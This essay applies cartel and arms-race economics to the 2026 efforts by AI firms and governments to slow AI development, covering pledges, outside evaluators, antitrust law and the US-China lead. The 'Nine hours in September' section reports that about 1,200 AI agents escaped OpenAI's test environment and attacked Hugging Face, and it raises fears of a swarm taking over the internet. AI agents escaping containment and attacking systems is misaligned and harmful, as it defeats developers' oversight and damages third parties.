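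How long a cartel lasts is a poor measure of how much of the gap it closes, because firms can keep meeting without raising prices. Most studies find that prices rose after a cartel formed, but few compare them with what firms would have charged without it. One study that made this comparison found that an English coal cartel that operated between 1770 and 1845 raised prices by about 6% to 8%. A few other cartels, such as the bromine cartel in some periods, came close to the price that would maximise their members' total profits.

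### Why rivalry moves elsewhere

When rivals can compete in two ways, limiting one makes the other more attractive. The Tullock contest model shows how much of the saving from a limit can be lost when rivals shift to the other.

Suppose two states compete for a prize of 100, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined naval strength. Each unit of money buys one unit of strength if spent on battleships, but only half a unit if spent on cruisers. Without a treaty, each state spends 25 on battleships and nothing on cruisers.

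Suppose a treaty caps each state's spending on battleships at B. A state that spends B on battleships and c on cruisers has strength B + c/2. When both states have the same strength S, another unit spent on cruisers is worth 12.5/S. Each state therefore buys cruisers until S reaches 12.5, so c = 25 − 2B for any cap up to 12.5.

| Cap on battleships | Spent on cruisers | Total spent by each | Net payoff of each |
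|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A complete ban on battleships saves no money. Cruisers are less effective, but this handicaps both sides equally, so each state spends as much on them as it would have spent on battleships. A moderate cap works better because each state keeps enough battleships that adding a few cruisers barely affects its chance of winning.

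A cap also saves less when the substitute is better. If money spent on cruisers bought 90% as much strength as the same money spent on battleships, even the best cap would cut each state's spending only from 25 to 22.5.

Negotiators can limit the substitutes too, as the naval powers did in 1930, but they must agree on each new limit and find a way to verify it. Cartels face the same problem. Norwegian cement producers and German coal producers apparently responded to higher cartel prices by expanding their capacity. Some European steel cartels therefore also restricted their members' investment. After Britain banned most price agreements in 1956, firms in industries that relied heavily on advertising spent slightly less on it, which suggests they had been using it to compete while prices were fixed.

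Individual fishing quotas avoid much of this problem because they divide the catch, so a crew can't claim a larger share of the fish by using a bigger boat. Cartels can do something similar by fixing each member's share of the market, and Stigler thought this was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts. States in an arms race can't divide what they are competing for so easily, because each wants an advantage over the other, or at least protection against the other gaining one.

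### Easy agreements and hard races

The agreements that rivals sign are not a fair sample of those they might have signed. Suppose an agreement would have an 80% chance of lasting ten years in each of 50 easy races and a 20% chance in each of 50 hard ones. If rivals sign agreements in 40 of the easy races and 5 of the hard ones, then on average 33 of the 45 agreements would last, or 73%. Applying that figure to a hard race would overestimate the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

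The survival rate of signed treaties leaves out failures such as the great powers' attempts to limit aircraft and armies between the wars.

Secret cheating ended few of these agreements. Japan and the United States announced their withdrawals from the naval and ABM treaties, respectively, and New START expired on a known date. Selection may also explain this pattern, since rivals who feared secret cheating may never have signed, just as Fearon suspects that they seldom negotiate seriously. The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, partly because members could join without accepting inspections and partly because some had little desire for the weapons.

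Samples of cartels are also biased toward long-lived ones, which have more time to be discovered. Suppose that half of all cartels last one year and the other half last nine, so the true average is five. If a cartel's chance of being found is proportional to its lifespan, nine out of ten cartels found will be long-lived ones, and the average lifespan of all those found will be 8.2 years. Levenstein and Suslow warn that their sample of 81 cartels probably overstates the typical lifespan for this reason. But the sample could also understate it, because prosecutors cut many of those cartels short and some of the most durable cartels may never have been discovered.

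Selection can also make agreements look less effective than they are. Firms may be more likely to form a cartel when prices are already falling, and governments may wait to introduce quotas until a fishery is in trouble. In a simple comparison, problems that began before the agreement could then look like its effects.

Comparisons within a single case avoid some of these biases. Alaskan halibut crews used to race one another for fish until the fleet reached a total limit. When individual quotas replaced that race, the season grew from days to months, with the same fish and many of the same crews. The naval powers limited their battleships but competed in cruisers, although the same governments were negotiating over both. Rivals in a harder race may lack both of the halibut crews' advantages, a catch that officials could weigh and a government that could make everyone obey.

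## Can AI developers and governments agree to slow down?

By early December 2026, AI developers and governments had agreed to admit some outside evaluators and to keep talking, but they had not agreed to slow down. The heads of the leading American AI companies had publicly called for slower development. Two of those companies, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), had held back some of their own work, but each decided for itself when to stop and restart. The United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers, but had set no limits on what either could build.

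| Step in 2026 | Commitment | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic's new safety policy | No pause unless it has a significant lead | Mostly Anthropic | None in the policy |
| July: employees' statement | None, only a request to the US government | Nobody | None |
| September: evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Access like an employee's | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
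| September: White House Accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Auditors and board committees | None in law |
| September: US–China talks | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | Nobody | None |
| November: Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks before training its next model | Anthropic | None |
| November: law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive | Tests and waiting periods for all leading developers | Agencies or licensed testers | A block on training or release |
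| November: OpenAI's proposal | Limits for developers to agree on | Nobody named | None named |

### Promises with conditions

Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could lead companies to invest less in safety than would be best for them collectively. They wrote that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating, lose little when others don't reciprocate, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if everyone cheats. Apart from trust, these conditions correspond to the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

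Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The change makes sense for a company that expects its rivals to keep going, since in the prisoner's dilemma a player whose rival races scores 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. But it lets Anthropic continue when rivals are close behind, which is when leaders take the fewest precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

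Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's leaders called in June for a temporary industry-wide slowdown, warning that AI could soon design and train its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, replied that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, describes Anthropic's pledge at the time as applying only if every rival did the same. A conditional promise can work between two rivals, but when there are many, a single refusal releases all the others.

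The next month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge helps in a stag hunt, because each side holds back only if it is confident that the other will too.

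### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of an incident in July. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

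He doubted that a pause would have achieved much in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its work, much as an employee would have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
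- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly backed Amodei within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. But they had not agreed on what slowing down meant. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the July attack, because about 95% of the agents were running a model that OpenAI used only internally.

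David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was just a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. This is a poor test of sincerity, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a company that truly wants everyone to hold back still does better by racing if it expects its rivals to race.

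OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company called the pause a "real competitive cost" and said it made such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

### What the evaluators can do

Outside evaluators could fill that gap in knowledge. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators station inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying evaluators could check at the level of "nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. He expects voluntary standards to work better with evaluators in place.

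In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The public thus learned from METR that Anthropic had been speeding up while calling for a slower pace, but METR had no power to make Anthropic slow down.

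The newsletter thezvi argues that AI companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman found the same obstacle in arms control.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the company had already moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

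The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The figure, which comes from Anthropic itself, suggests that the delay was useful, but it doesn't show how much safer the next model will be.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic set the original date, will choose the new one and decides what counts as satisfactory progress. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. Investors could sue over a false statement, but that doesn't entitle them to make the company wait.

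Anthropic may not have sacrificed enough through the delay to convince its rivals that it was serious. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models on 22 September and 9 November. A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would give up a few weeks, but not that it would accept falling behind.

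Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to develop more capable ones. Safety work is exempt, and the company decides what counts as safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a developer produces a leading model every four months, and all development stops during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, while 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

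The theory would predict the difference between the two waiting periods, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals each day, while a legal requirement makes its rivals wait too. Amodei's proposed law would also require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would block the training or release of models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. If Congress passed it, the law would turn a promise that Anthropic can revise into a binding rule.

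### Standards without a referee

OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

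They propose measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI promised to publish its scores over time, even though they are commercially sensitive.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its scores on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore lead developers to compete on reasoning techniques instead, much as the limits on battleships led navies to compete on cruisers. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity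 with other tests, which could reduce this problem.

Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. They rely on an agreement between developers, while Amodei wants the law to decide. The two proposals still suggest a compromise, in which a law could use OpenAI's measure. Amodei welcomed that measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

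The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business joined in September, has dates but no limit on development. After officials met the companies on 3 December, CNA (2026) reported these milestones:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce a process for making sure that models don't use digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
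- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The Accord is voluntary, the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and they could meet every milestone without delaying a model. It could still make it easier to agree on a slower pace later, because companies that trust each other's controls have less to fear from holding back.

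### Why an agreement might be illegal

American antitrust law allows a company to slow down alone, but it may prohibit companies from agreeing to slow down together. As Holland & Knight explain, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, whatever their effect. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

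A pact to slow AI development could count as a limit on output under antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks that if a court saw the pact as only a limit on output, a safety argument probably wouldn't save it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

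A company can legally hold back alone, but holding back while rivals race ahead is its worst outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back if rivals do would work better, but it looks like an offer to form an illegal agreement. The monitoring that a slowdown would need also resembles the methods that help cartels last, such as reporting sales to a third party.

Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, seeking to represent a nationwide class. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic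 and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

The plaintiffs will have to show more than a shared opinion, because four executives can agree that the industry should slow down without agreeing to slow their own companies. The complaint contains no internal documents. The companies worked together privately for weeks, which may matter more, depending on what they discussed.

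Even the risk of a lawsuit can discourage restraint, because plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, expected damages of more than 2 would outweigh each company's gain from mutual restraint, so every company would prefer the race.

### Safe harbours and waivers

Some laws give competitors partial protection when they cooperate. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. If the partners notify the government in time, plaintiffs can collect only their actual losses instead of triple that amount. The act suits a joint project on AI safety better than a slowdown because it generally doesn't protect a promise to limit research outside the venture.

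Whether companies need a waiver therefore depends on what they want to agree on. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the two very differently. Companies can also admit evaluators without coordinating with anyone. Altman may be right that this work can start now, even if Amodei is also right that shared limits on computing power or training runs would need the government's help.

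An antitrust waiver could make a slowdown agreement enforceable as well as remove the threat of lawsuits. If Congress made a slowdown lawful, the companies could write penalties into a contract and ask a court to enforce them, which members of an illegal cartel can't do. A law that set the pace directly would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that merely obey the same rule haven't made an agreement.

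Neither an antitrust exemption for AI companies nor regulation looked likely in 2026. Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and want to structure safety talks without one until Washington provides leadership.

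### Who pays for a slowdown?

Critics have good reason to distrust a pact between the leading companies. Subscribers would wait longer for better products, and might pay more for them if rivals had less reason to compete. Companies that meet regularly to discuss their pace could also discuss prices. A freeze would protect whoever was ahead, and new rules would burden small competitors most. A $10 million audit is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% for one that earns $100 million.

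In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers of AI worse, but disagrees that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. Amodei may be sincere, but his company would still have an interest in the rules.

The case for a slowdown has to rest on what it does for people outside the companies. Suppose that two companies gain 4 between them by holding back, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and that their customers lose 10 because better products arrive later. Suppose also that a disaster would cost everyone else 1,000. Leaving aside what the companies and their customers would lose in a disaster, the effects are:

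| Reduction in the chance of disaster | Companies | Customers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | −10 | 0 | −6 |
| 1 percentage point | +4 | −10 | +10 | +4 |
| 2 percentage points | +4 | −10 | +20 | +14 |

The companies gain the same amount in every row, so their support doesn't show that an agreement is good for anyone else. Their opposition wouldn't show that it was bad either, because if they lost 4 by holding back instead of gaining 4, a reduction of two percentage points would still leave society 6 better off.

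The plaintiffs argue that a competitive market allows for both responsibility and progress, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. That argument works for dangers that customers can avoid. People who distrust one company's chatbot can switch to another. But a disaster caused by one company's AI could harm people who had never used it, including the customers of more careful rivals. A company that spends more on preventing such a disaster bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

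Shared danger can make companies hold back to protect their own profits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but perhaps less than the public would want. So although the danger is a good reason for limits, it is a weak reason to let the companies set them. Karpf, the plaintiffs and Amodei disagree about this less than they seem to. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation, and Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

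Amodei also says that obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm, and that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Both measures would give outsiders some protection if companies had too much influence over the federal rules. However, thezvi worries that companies could game risk reports, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping a separate policy.

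### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November. It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

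A channel like this can keep rivals from mistaking an accident for an attack. It could also help with a later agreement, since false alarms harm rivals who punish every suspected breach. But it doesn't change what either side gains by developing AI faster.

In November, the two leaders reached an understanding that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA notes that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after their talks. Without a text, the two governments could easily disagree about what counts as a military decision or human involvement. Even if both follow it, they can keep building more capable models.

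Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September proposal by saying that whoever wins AI wins. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to restrain China's AI development and preserve American dominance, though this was not a formal statement of Chinese policy. The objection is easy to understand, because Amodei wants to slow down while keeping restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. As in Fearon's bargaining problem, the leader wants a pause that preserves its lead, while the side that is behind has little reason to accept one unless it expects to do even worse in the race.

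### If only American developers slowed down

Amodei has said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. He says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In December, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that the United States would probably keep its lead if American developers slowed down.

The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. Chinese models have trailed the best American models by about seven months on average, measured by release dates. The leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers close about half of that gap by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. They also save time and money by copying proven methods and buying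 training data after it becomes cheap. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader.

Suppose first that American developers limit the computing power they use. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share slows progress less than it might seem. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so each doubling would add about three months to the lead if all four counted equally. Halving American computing power would then reduce the lead from 13 months to about 10 before drafting. If drafting still halved the lead, the actual lead would fall from about 6.5 months to 5.

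American developers could instead keep working at full speed but release each new model six months later. Chinese developers would then wait about six months longer to learn from each model, so the gap might not shrink at all. ChinaTalk doesn't count this as slowing down, because capabilities inside American companies would grow as fast as before. The delay would give the companies more time to test a model before the public could misuse it, but would do less to prevent models from escaping control during development.

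The evidence for these figures is thin. Nobody can directly measure how much a Chinese model draws on American ones, and release dates may understate the American lead, perhaps by two months, because American companies often keep their best models private for a while. The gap also varies by skill and seems smallest in writing software, the skill that matters most for AI that helps build better AI.

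American developers are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead could grow towards 13 months, which would leave more room to slow down. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

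ChinaTalk's estimate strengthens the case for the United States to adopt limits without waiting for China. The United States could probably slow down for a few months and keep its lead, and perhaps for longer if Chinese progress slowed too. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the lead he describes. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, a delay that long would end the American lead. The United States could prevent that only if China accepted limits too, and the agreements the two governments have announced contain none.
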